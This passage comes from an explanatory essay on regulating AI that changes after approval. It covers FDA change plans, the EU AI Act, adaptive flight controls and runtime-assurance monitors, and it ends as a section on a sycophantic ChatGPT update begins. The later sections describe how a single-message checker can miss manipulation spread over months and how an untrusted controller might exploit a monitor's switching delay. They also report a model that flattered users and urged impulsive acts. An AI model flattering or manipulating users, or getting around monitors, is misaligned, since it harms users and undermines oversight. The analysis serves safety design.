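The simplest remedy is to compare every update with the original version, as Afdideh and colleagues did. In the table, this would stop the decline at version 3, which is 3.8 points below the original. The intensive care alarm example in FDA's guidance also sets its margin relative to the original device.

However, comparing each new version only with the original doesn't protect later improvements. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Comparing them only with the original was almost the same as approving everything, because a version could get much worse and still be better than the original.

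FDA recommends testing against both the original and the most recent version. This is better than either comparison alone, but it can still miss a gradual decline. Suppose good updates have raised the alarm's sensitivity from 90% to 96%. Four updates that each lose 1.9 points would bring it down to 88.4%, yet none would be more than 2 points below either the previous version or the original.

Feng and colleagues close this gap by comparing each update with every version approved so far. In the alarm example, the second of those four updates would fail because it would be 3.8 points below the best version. They also limit the expected number of bad approvals, which in their simulations could be no more than 0.2 over 15 rounds of updates. Each test uses up part of this allowance, so a maker that tests many versions has to meet a stricter standard for each.

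This also makes it harder for good updates to pass. In the simulation with alternating improvements and declines, comparing only with the last version gave the best average performance, because that policy approved improvements more readily. Still, the researchers found that their stricter policies prevented bio-creep without blocking many beneficial changes. The policies' guarantees assume that the patient population stays much the same. If the relative performance of versions keeps changing as new kinds of patients arrive, past results may not show which version is better.

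The public summary of Fibresolve's plan refers to a comparison with "the prior version". For version 2, that was the original. For version 3, it could mean version 2 alone, and a 10-point margin would then allow performance to decline substantially over several updates. Imvaria also tested version 2 against fixed minimums of 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity. These would eventually stop a decline if Imvaria kept using them, but 30% is far below version 2's sensitivity of 44.6%.

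FDA may not notice gradual losses when a maker next files a submission. The agency asks for a summary of changes made under the plan but doesn't intend to reassess whether each one was adequate. Once it has cleared a changed version in a new submission, other makers can use that version as the comparator for their own devices, so the reference point can move for a whole group of products.

### Few devices have a plan

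Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, found that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. As Eglovitch reported, they also checked what the public could learn about each plan. They found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. They found all four for 72%.

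These figures concern public reporting, so a missing element may be in the confidential version that FDA reviewed. But a hospital can't check an update against a protocol it hasn't seen. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* covers 34 radiology devices with plans, using data up to April 2026. Their public summaries didn't describe continuous performance monitoring or specify how much drift would lead to retraining. For nine of the 34, FDA's database didn't match the device's summary.

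It isn't clear why so few makers use plans. Dabek and colleagues found that companies with different levels of experience had obtained them, and concluded that there must be barriers nobody has identified. One may be that a maker has to know which changes it wants before it applies. A company that is still learning how hospitals use its product may prefer to file later. But use seems to be growing, since FDA cleared 22 of the 34 radiology devices in 2025.

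Other countries have adopted the same idea. Japan introduced a procedure for approving planned device changes in 2020. In 2023, FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator published five shared principles for change plans, which Citeline's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices* describes as a foundation for harmonizing their rules. The EU's AI Act also exempts planned changes from a new assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan has to be.

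### Does any authorized device learn continuously?

There is no clear public example of an FDA-authorized device that learns continuously. Afdideh and colleagues describe AI devices on the market as generally locked and add that even changes within an authorized plan require controlled validation. "Generally" allows for exceptions, and the public summaries are too incomplete to rule one out. Fibresolve isn't an exception, because Imvaria built and tested version 2 before releasing it.

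The law doesn't prohibit continuous learning. FDA says it will consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, but it regards such plans as more complex and encourages makers to discuss them with the agency early. It also suggests limiting what the software may change. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan isn't "blanket permission for autonomous learning".

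The tests in a modification protocol are also hard to run every night. A ward might have three emergencies in a day, too few to show whether last night's version lost 2 points of sensitivity, and doctors may need weeks to agree on whether an alarm was justified. The software could instead test each version on a large set of older records, but those wouldn't include the recent changes in patients that it was meant to learn from.

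Boundaries are more practical when the software can change very little. Suppose the alarm sounds when a patient's risk score reaches a threshold, and the software may only adjust that threshold each night, between 60 and 70. On any set of test patients, the alarm will miss the most emergencies at 70 and give the most false alarms at 60. The maker can therefore measure the worst result of each kind on those patients before release by testing only these two settings. If the software may change all of the model's parameters, there are no two extreme versions to test.

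## The EU rule for systems that keep learning: a hospital with four linked AI tools

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also exempts changes that a maker planned at the first assessment, and it has a separate provision for software that keeps learning after release, such as an alarm that adjusts itself every night. The Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they belong to a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. Others are high-risk because they are used in one of eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, education and law enforcement. The provider, the company that sells the system under its own name, must first complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

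### The wording of the rule

Five passages of the AI Act deal with systems that change. The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), except for the last two rows, which follow the European Commission's *Article 15* and *Recital 128*.

| Passage | Content |
|---|---|
| Article 3(23) | A "substantial modification" is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose |
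| Article 43(4) | A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes to the system "and its performance" are exempt if the provider pre-determined and documented them at the first assessment |
| Annex IV, point 2(f) | The documentation must include "a detailed description of pre-determined changes" and the technical means of keeping the system compliant |
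| Article 15(4) | Providers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate feedback loops from biased outputs, or reduce them as far as possible |
| Recital 128 | Pre-determined changes are exempt if the provider also assessed them at the first assessment |

Under Article 43(4) alone, the alarm's maker could document that the alarm will move its threshold between 60 and 70 each night, and not test either setting. Recital 128 differs slightly and suggests that documentation isn't enough. A recital explains a law's purpose and isn't binding by itself, but courts use it to interpret the articles. Point 2(g) of Annex IV also suggests that documentation isn't enough, because it requires signed test reports that cover the pre-determined changes.

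The Act doesn't define "detailed", however. The alarm's maker could describe the same nightly learning in at least three ways:

- The alarm will adapt to the hospital's patients.
- The alarm may adjust its threshold each night.
- The alarm may adjust its threshold between 60 and 70, and must catch at least 72% of emergencies in the maker's test records.

Only the last version gives an inspector a result to check in June. The wording of the exemption is also a good argument for requiring that version, because the exemption covers pre-determined changes to the system "and its performance", and the other two descriptions don't include performance.

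It is also unclear how far the exemption extends beyond automatic learning. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which doesn't obviously include engineers retraining a model and releasing a new version. The provider can still rely on Article 3(23), under which a change it has "foreseen or planned" isn't a substantial modification, though this may be a looser test than the exemption's "pre-determined".

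*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that feedback loops are a problem because a model's outputs can alter the data it later receives. Suppose the alarm warns nurses about a patient, they treat her quickly, and she recovers. Since no emergency followed, the software might record the warning as a false alarm and learn not to alert nurses to similar patients. Keeping the threshold between 60 and 70 would limit the harm, but the software would still be learning from correct warnings recorded as false alarms.

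### When the rules apply

The requirements for high-risk systems aren't in force yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
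| Products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Omnibus left Article 43(4) unchanged and didn't formally postpone Article 43, but that article has little effect until the requirements it refers to start to apply.

Systems on the market before the new dates don't have to meet the requirements unless their design changes significantly. This exemption includes new copies of the same model, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A recruitment vendor that starts selling a tool to private companies in November 2027 could avoid the assessment by not changing the design significantly, which gives it a reason not to make improvements.

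The Commission's AI Office has been preparing guidelines on substantial modification, which were still forthcoming in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The draft guidelines the Commission released on May 19 instead cover which systems are high-risk, as Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports. In September, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* still described the supporting guidance as evolving.

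CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Its paper, by the information systems professor Daniel Schnurr, is part of a series to which members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input. Schnurr wants the guidelines to list changes that count as substantial and changes that don't, as EU guidance on medical device software already does. The US plans for pre-approved changes would be another obvious model.

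### One update, four tools

CERRE illustrates the rule with a hospital that uses four AI tools from different vendors for its surgical patients. Each tool has passed its own assessment, but three of them depend on another tool's output.

| Tool | Purpose | Input from another tool |
|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates the risk of death or major complications within 30 days | None |
| B | Suggests anesthetic doses during surgery | A's risk rating, so that it can be more cautious with high-risk patients |
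| C | Warns ward staff when a patient is deteriorating | A's risk class, so that it can warn sooner about high-risk patients |
| D | Helps allocate beds and plan discharges | C's estimate of the chance of deterioration |

A's vendor retrains it on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor declared this kind of update in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the vendors of B and C validated their tools using A's old scores.

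In an invented example, A classes patients as high-risk if their estimated risk is at least 15%. The old version put 200 elderly patients a year at 18%, while the new version correctly puts them at 10%, which moves them into the low-risk class. About 20 of them will deteriorate after surgery. C catches 90% of such cases with its strict threshold for high-risk patients and 75% with its looser threshold for low-risk patients, so it used to warn staff about 18 of the 20 and now warns them about 15. Three more patients a year deteriorate without a warning, although A has become more accurate and C has not changed.

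An automatic check on C's inputs might not detect this, because C still receives the same two labels, "high" and "low". But the low-risk class now includes elderly patients who weren't in it when C's vendor chose the looser threshold. B may also suggest larger doses for these patients, and D may recommend sending some of them home too early. The looser threshold would cause fewer false alarms, so the hospital might prefer the new balance, but nobody has assessed it.

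On a literal reading of Article 3(23), nobody has to carry out a new assessment. A's vendor made a planned change, the vendors of B and C made no change, and the hospital only connected the tools. CERRE asks how to locate a substantial modification in such a case and who should be responsible for it, but leaves both questions to future guidance.

Other parts of the Act offer some protection. Article 15(4) also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with other systems, and their technical documentation must describe how they interact with other AI systems. But CERRE finds that the Act contains little on how companies should notify each other of modifications. C's vendor might learn about A's update only when its own monitoring shows that C is missing more emergencies.

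A more precise operating envelope would help. If C's documentation stated that its test results hold only with scores from version 4 of A, the hospital would know that version 5 takes C outside its envelope. Before installing version 5, the hospital could run last year's patient records through both versions of A and compare C's warnings. During this test, elderly patients would still get version 4's less accurate risk scores.

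### Retraining, a new cut-off and a swapped model

CERRE also describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer started using the tool to decide on promotions, gave it attendance records and added video analysis, those changes would probably be a substantial modification, unless the first assessment covered them. The retailer would then become the provider of the modified tool and have to assess it.

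Smaller changes are harder to classify. CERRE leaves the following three open, but the Act's wording seems to favor an answer for each.

| Change | Which way it leans | What could reverse this |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer retrains the tool on the last 12 months of applications | No new assessment, if the vendor planned for it | Results shift between demographic groups by more than the plan allowed |
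| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | No new assessment | The new settings are outside the range the vendor tested |
| The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool, which significantly affects accuracy | New assessment | The plan covered such a replacement and set the tests it had to pass |

Routine retraining uses the same kind of data for the same purpose. But CERRE gives retraining that affects accuracy for different groups as an example of a change that can affect compliance. The plan would therefore need to limit differences in accuracy between groups, as well as set a schedule for retraining. It would also need to address feedback from the tool's own output. If the retailer trains the tool on which applicants it hired, and interviewers met only people the tool had ranked highly, the tool would partly be learning from its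 own earlier rankings.

The vendor provided the settings for the weights and cut-off, so it must have foreseen that customers would use them. Lowering the cut-off seems fairly harmless, since it only adds people to the shortlist, but changing the weights could matter more. A retailer that gives more weight to unbroken employment would rank applicants who took parental leave lower, and the vendor may never have tested that setting.

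For the swapped model, the vendor could point to a sentence in its first assessment such as "we may update the underlying model". That would show the vendor foresaw the change, but not how the tool will perform afterwards. The exemption for learning systems doesn't help much either, because the tool changed when the vendor replaced part of it, not through learning. Recital 128 also lists a change of software architecture among the changes that may call for a new assessment. The vendor would be in a stronger position if it had set tests in advance and the new model had passed them.

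CERRE points out that under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, makers doing a new assessment don't need to repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect. It is somewhat unclear when the duty to reassess begins. Vendors often try out a new version on a random share of their users, and CERRE notes that this could count as either research or deployment of the modified system.

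### How broad should the first assessment be?

Because planned changes are exempt, a vendor that describes more changes at the start will need fewer assessments later. Its customers also benefit. If the recruitment vendor's first assessment covers promotions, the retailer can use the tool for promotions without becoming its provider. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice because it determines which companies have to do the reassessments.

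In the United States, the FDA can refuse a change plan that is too vague. Under the AI Act, providers of most systems with listed uses assess themselves without an outside body. The recruitment vendor therefore writes the plan, judges whether it is detailed enough, and later decides whether a change falls within it. National authorities can intervene afterwards, but they don't approve the plan in advance.

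The Act is stricter when an outside assessor, called a notified body, has certified a system under the Act's own procedure, which can happen with biometric systems. The provider must tell the assessor about any change that could affect compliance, and the assessor decides whether a new assessment is needed. These certificates expire, after at most four years for listed uses, whereas a recruitment vendor that assesses itself has no certificate to renew.

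The argument for allowing broad assessments is that developers update AI systems all the time, often to improve them. If every update risked a new assessment, A's vendor might not have improved the tool's scores for elderly patients. CERRE therefore recommends that routine changes generally stay exempt from new assessments. A broader assessment also means more work for a vendor that follows the rules, because it has to document tests for the changes it plans.

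The argument against is that a broad plan can cover versions very unlike the one the provider tested, just as Amgen's patent claims extended far beyond its examples. Amgen's competitor had the money and the motive to challenge those claims, but an applicant rejected by the recruitment tool probably won't know that a change plan exists. Small planned updates can also add up, as the alarm's losses of sensitivity did. CERRE suggests periodically checking whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns that this would mean more work for providers. The check would be most useful for self-assessed systems, because they have no certificate that expires.

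It seems reasonable to let providers plan a wide range of changes if they have tested the limits of that range, as the alarm's maker can by testing thresholds of 60 and 70. A plan that only permits the provider to retrain shouldn't be treated the same way.

### General-purpose systems and agents

The rule for substantial modification compares a changed system with the one the provider assessed. A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't high-risk when it goes on sale, so it doesn't go through a conformity assessment. Without one, there is no assessed version to compare against when its developer replaces the model or adds new abilities.

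The Act deals with this partly through Article 25, under which a company that gives such a system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. This works well when a company builds a recruitment tool on top of a chatbot. But suppose a company gives all its employees a general assistant, and human resources staff start using it to summarize CVs and compare candidates. CERRE finds it unclear whether the company has become the provider of a high-risk system. Nobody decided to deploy the assistant for recruitment, so there was no obvious moment for an assessment.

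The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems would settle some of these cases. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a system's intended purpose will include high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's own examples promote them. The draft also covers agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The guidelines could make more providers carry out a first assessment, but they would still have to work out how to describe a system with so many uses.

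Agents with stored memory add another difficulty. A recruitment agent, for example, might keep notes on its users' decisions. If a manager turns down several applicants with long commutes, the agent could record this as a preference and then rank similar applicants lower for every job. Its behavior would have changed without the vendor releasing an update or the retailer changing a setting.

Whether this counts as "a change to an AI system" depends on whether the notes are part of the system or another input. Recital 128's phrase about automatically adapting how functions are carried out seems to fit the agent's memory well. If so, the vendor could use the exemption for learning systems but would have to determine in advance how the notes may affect rankings, which is hard when users can write almost anything.

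CERRE also lists new external tools among the changes that can alter a system's risks. An agent with access to a company's systems may start doing high-risk work without anyone assigning it. For example, a general assistant asked to "sort out the applications" might rank the candidates itself. CERRE thinks Article 25 is poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behavior.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace. This is their legal analysis; no court has ruled on the question. Their conclusion doesn't rule out all agents with memory. If the recruitment agent logged each note and the rankings it affected, the vendor could find the note about commuting and delete it. As of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance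 on agents or on behavior that changes during use.

Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing all the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and everyone it affects. They also discuss restricting an agent's permissions outside the model. For instance, the retailer's own software could block the agent from sending rejection emails, whatever the agent had written in its notes. This limit wouldn't prevent unfair rankings, so the vendor would still need to test for them.

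## Adaptive flight control: certifying limits instead of behavior

Software outside the model limits the recruitment agent by blocking its rejection emails. Aircraft engineers have taken this approach much further. Since the 1950s they have worked on controllers that adjust themselves in flight and have struggled to describe their behavior in advance.

### Why a learned function breaks the chain

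Developers of airborne software usually follow a standard called DO-178C, which US and European regulators accept as a way to show that software is fit to fly. They break down what the aircraft must do into increasingly detailed written requirements, write code to meet each one, and test the code against it.

Suppose an airliner must warn its crew when it descends below 500 feet with the landing gear up. One software requirement might set how often the program reads the altitude, and another might set what it does when two altimeters disagree. An auditor can trace either requirement to its code and test, or trace any line of code back to the requirement behind it. Developers have to explain or remove code that serves no requirement, because it might do something nobody asked for.

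A neural network can pass much of this audit without anyone learning how it behaves. Its code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and a few test inputs may be enough to run every line. The network's behavior comes from its weights, and no developer wrote a requirement for any single weight. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, lists the lack of a link between requirements and weights among the main gaps in current certification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) agrees in a conference paper (2026) that breaking down requirements may not fully describe a learned system's behavior.

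EASA's alternative is "learning assurance", its equivalent of development assurance for traditional software (Werner, 2025, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*). Developers define an operational design domain, which resembles an operating envelope, and use it to choose the training data (Werner, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*). An auditor can then trace the data and the tests to the domain, but still not the individual weights. If the weights also change in flight, the training evidence covers only their initial values.

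### The X-15 and its self-adjusting controls

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew above 100 kilometers in the 1960s. Its control system steadied it by moving the tail surfaces to counter unwanted rotation. The gain is how far the surfaces move for a given rate of rotation. The surfaces have little effect in very thin air, so the gain should be high there, but the same gain in thick air can make the aircraft oscillate.

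On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the control gains. The third had the MH-96, an adaptive system that set its own gains. It raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then tried to keep the gain at that level. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), this meant that the designers didn't need accurate advance knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics.

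The MH-96 met all its performance specifications in seven acceptance flights and flew 65 times in total. It helped most as the X-15 re-entered the atmosphere, when conditions changed fastest. In a simulator, pilots using the MH-96 could fly versions of the aircraft that were impossible to control without it.

However, the gain often differed from what the design intended. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements could push it too low, while slack in the mechanical controls could leave it too high. Pilots rarely noticed, but on two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. This happened because the X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, and pitch control had used all their available movement. NASA found that large, slow signals had masked the small oscillations that the MH-96 used to set its gain, so the gain rose when it should have fallen.

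The third X-15 crashed on November 15, 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstructed the flight:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 drops from its carrier aircraft and climbs |
| 10:31:07 | A motor in a wingtip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system for almost three minutes |
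| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts to swing the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Oscillation in the adaptive controls produced the forces that destroyed the aircraft, although the controls did not start this sequence. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Barshi and colleagues think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the system when he switched to manual control, though his workload was extremely high. They also think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground controllers had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction.

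In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the aircraft's behavior with a detailed computer model and proposed a "provably correct" adaptive design. A proof like this applies only to the aircraft and faults represented in the model, and a fault such as an arcing motor in a wingtip experiment is easy to leave out.

### NASA's F-15 and a network that learned in flight

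In the 2000s NASA tested a neural network on a heavily modified F-15. The network compared the aircraft's response with the one engineers wanted, and could adjust its weights 80 times a second to reduce the difference. It was tiny by current standards, with only seven weights in the part for pitch (nose up or down). Engineers knew what each of those weights did, but couldn't predict the values they would reach.

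*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes an experiment in which the flight computer froze half of the horizontal tail to imitate damage. Pulling the stick back then produced more roll than pitch. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10. Without the network, most ratings were 3 or 4. With it, the pilots generally found pitch control better, but one pilot encountered a rolling oscillation in two of his three tests and rated sideways control 7.

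The rolling happened partly because engineers had made the network ignore small errors so that it wouldn't constantly adjust to them. A change in one weight had helped cause the rolling, and another weight could have corrected it, but the roll errors were too small to trigger any learning. Shrinking the range of ignored errors, called the "dead zone", would have let the network respond, but might have made it too sensitive.

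The pilots were adapting too. One rated the damaged aircraft 6 and 5 on the two parts of the task at his first attempt, and 3 on both when he tried again on a later date. He had learned to fly the aircraft without help from the network, which left less room for the network to improve the ratings.

A second experiment made the aircraft less stable in pitch, and here the network helped much more. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, measured the phase margin, which is how much extra lag a control system can tolerate before it becomes unstable:

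| Simulated failure (more negative is worse) | Phase margin without the network | Phase margin with the network |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | 17.4° | 46.3° |

These results would be hard to use in a certificate because the network's weights kept changing when the pilot repeated one of the test maneuvers at the −1.50 setting. As they changed, the aircraft followed the desired response more closely but lost some of its margin against fast oscillations. The network had no measurement of that margin, so it would have started to respond only once the aircraft was oscillating. Bosworth had to treat the weights as fixed at their average values to calculate the margins in the table, so a regulator who approved the figure of 46.3° would be approving the controller only with those fixed weights.

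The analysis is easier if the controller adapts less. *In-Flight Suppression of a Destabilized F/A-18 Structural Mode*, by Wall, VanZwieten and colleagues, describes a later system for NASA's Space Launch System rocket. The system multiplies a conventional controller's gain by an adjustable factor. As with the alarm's threshold, engineers can study a range of values for one factor much more easily than every combination of a network's weights.

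NASA could fly the F-15 network without predicting its weights because the aircraft didn't depend on the network. It ran on a single research processor, while a separate set of redundant flight computers enforced limits and ran safety monitors. In a later presentation, Bosworth reported that the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs.

### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance makes this separation the basis of the safety argument. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed an early version, called Simplex, in the 1990s. It has three parts: a complex controller that nobody has to trust, a simple backup that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches between them. They work together like this:

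1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor reads the sensors and calculates what would happen if the backup took over at the next opportunity.
3. If the backup could still keep the aircraft within its limits, the monitor lets the command through.
4. Otherwise, the monitor disconnects the complex controller and the backup flies the aircraft.
5. The complex controller gets control back only when the aircraft is well clear of the limit, so that the two don't keep alternating.

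US Air Force F-16s have had a related system since 2014. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, software rolls it upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. The system has saved several pilots. The complex controller here is the pilot, whose behavior engineers can't trace to written requirements either.

Suppose a learned controller flies a cargo drone that must stay at least 150 meters above the ground. The altimeter can be wrong by 10 meters. Reading it and switching to the backup takes up to one second, and the backup then reduces the descent rate by 4 meters per second every second. If the drone is descending at speed *v*, it falls up to *v* meters during the delay and another *v*²/8 meters before it levels off.

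| Descent rate | Fall during the delay | Fall during recovery | Allowance for altimeter error | Altimeter reading at which to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 12.5 m | 10 m | 182.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 20 m | 50 m | 10 m | 230 m |
| 30 m/s | 30 m | 112.5 m | 10 m | 302.5 m |

The table assumes a steady descent until the backup takes over, but an untrusted controller might dive more steeply during that one-second delay. If it can increase the descent rate from 20 to 22 meters per second, the drone falls 21 meters during the delay and 60.5 meters during recovery. The monitor has to switch at 241.5 meters instead of 230.

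With this correction, the maker can promise that the drone will stay above 150 meters whatever the learned controller does. The promise still holds if the maker retrains the controller or lets it learn every night, as long as the monitor, the backup and the drone's flight characteristics stay the same. None of the approaches in the earlier cases lets a certifier ignore as much of what the model has learned.

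### What the maker still has to describe

First, the limit itself may not cover every hazard. A minimum height of 150 meters above the ground does not protect the drone from a 200-meter radio mast. The drone also needs limits on speed, airspace and distance from other aircraft, and these can conflict. For example, a backup that always climbs to avoid the ground might climb into another drone.

The maker also has to describe what the monitor can sense. An altimeter that points straight down gives little warning of a cliff ahead. Sensors can also fail in ways that look normal. On the X-15, for example, large signals hid the oscillations that the MH-96 was tracking. The monitor therefore needs a rule for missing or contradictory readings, such as switching to the backup while there is still room to recover.

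Switching time is easy to underestimate. If the drone in the table is descending at 20 meters per second and the switch takes two seconds instead of one, the drone could fall to 130 meters. The time is much harder to bound if a person has to make the switch. Adams was in an inverted dive after a spin, and he had 17 seconds between the start of the final oscillation and the breakup.

The backup may be the hardest part to describe, because it needs working controls and has to recover the aircraft from every state in which the monitor might hand over control. Barshi and colleagues say one cause of the X-15 accident was that a failure in the MH-96 could interfere with the pilot's ability to control the aircraft. If damage halved the backup's ability to slow a descent, the drone would need 100 meters instead of 50 to recover from descending at 20 meters per second, and could fall to 100 meters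 above the ground. This is a problem for adaptive flight control, because engineers want it mainly for damaged aircraft, whose recovery distance is the least certain.

A monitor can compensate by switching to the backup earlier, but then the backup will fly the drone more often, including when nothing is wrong. The maker would still need to test whether the learned controller does its job. For example, the F-15's safety monitors could stop the network from endangering the aircraft, but pilots' ratings were needed to show that the network sometimes made the handling worse.

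### What aviation regulators allow

Regulators have so far moved toward certifying models that don't change in flight. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal is stricter than the Act on systems that keep learning. EASA told the trade publication Halldale, for its *Navigating the Runway*, that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Developers would retrain the model offline and release each update through a controlled, documented process.

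The proposal isn't yet law. EASA planned a second one for 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025). In June 2026 the agency released a draft of the third issue of its AI Concept Paper, which gives technical guidance. EASA says the draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and advanced automation with a remote human user or none present. Adding reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily allow models to keep learning in flight, because developers can train a model this way and then lock it.

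Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve systems that make decisions alongside people, or that people can override, before 2035. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants humans to remain the only decision-makers and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, published its AI roadmap in July 2024. It calls for different methods of assuring "learned" AI, whose models are locked, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Developers can assure a learned system during design and validation, according to a passage quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. A learning system might adapt in a way that weakens its "original safety profile", a phrase from the roadmap quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in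 aircraft*. The FAA suggests first gaining experience with AI on experimental aircraft and small drones.

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard to fill the gap left by DO-178C. The August 2025 draft covers only models that developers train offline on labeled examples and that do not adapt in use. It also goes no higher than level C on aviation's scale of software criticality, where level A is for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe. The draft would have excluded the F-15's network because it learned in flight, and it would exclude controllers that could crash an aircraft on their own because they would need a level above C. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026 after working through about 1,800 comments, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a target of December 31, 2026. A second issue of the standard is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement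 learning.

Runtime assurance could help with the restriction on criticality. Aviation's system-level guidelines let designers assign a lower assurance level to one component if an independent component, developed more rigorously, prevents the worst outcome. A learned controller might then qualify for level C because a level A monitor and backup protect the aircraft. ASTM International, another standards body, published a practice for runtime assurance in 2017 that initially applied to drones.

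It would not remove the restriction on learning in flight. If the monitor and backup work no matter what the controller learns, that restriction seems unnecessary for the hazards they cover. But regulators must also consider hazards that no monitor covers, and a controller that learned badly could leave the backup flying most of the time. Starting with fixed models is reasonable for now, because regulators can at least test their performance before release.

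### Harms without a measurable boundary

Runtime assurance can work outside aviation if people can measure how close the system is to causing harm and there is something safe to do instead. For instance, some insulin pumps stop delivering insulin when a sensor predicts that the patient's blood sugar will fall too low. Stopping is safe for a short time but not for a day, because the patient still needs insulin. An AI agent that makes purchases is an easier case, because a bank can refuse any payment above $500, however the agent decided to make it.

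Medical advice usually has neither a clear boundary nor a reliable fallback. "Take ibuprofen for the headache" is reasonable advice for many people and dangerous for someone with kidney disease, and the chatbot may not have the information to distinguish them. Refusing to answer isn't always safe either, because a person with chest pain who asks whether to call an ambulance needs to be told yes.

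A developer could prevent a lot of harm by using a second model to check each reply before the user sees it. If a chatbot would give 600 dangerous replies a day and the checker caught 99% of them, six would get through. But the checker is another learned function, so the 99% would come from tests and might not hold for new kinds of questions. The drone's monitor relies on a measured height and a known stopping distance, and there is no equivalent calculation for how far a sentence is from causing harm.

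Persuasion is harder still, because the harm may not be in any single message. A chatbot could talk someone out of taking their medication over three months of friendly conversations, each of which a checker would pass. A checker that looked at the whole history would still need to tell manipulation from ordinary disagreement about side effects. By the time the pattern was clear, switching to a safer chatbot wouldn't undo the change in the person's beliefs.

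## A chatbot update that passed its tests, and the behaviors that resist description

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please its users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. As with persuasion, this could do harm even if no single reply was dangerous. The update had passed most of OpenAI's checks. The company withdrew it within days and explained in unusual detail how the update had been approved.

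### How the model became flattering

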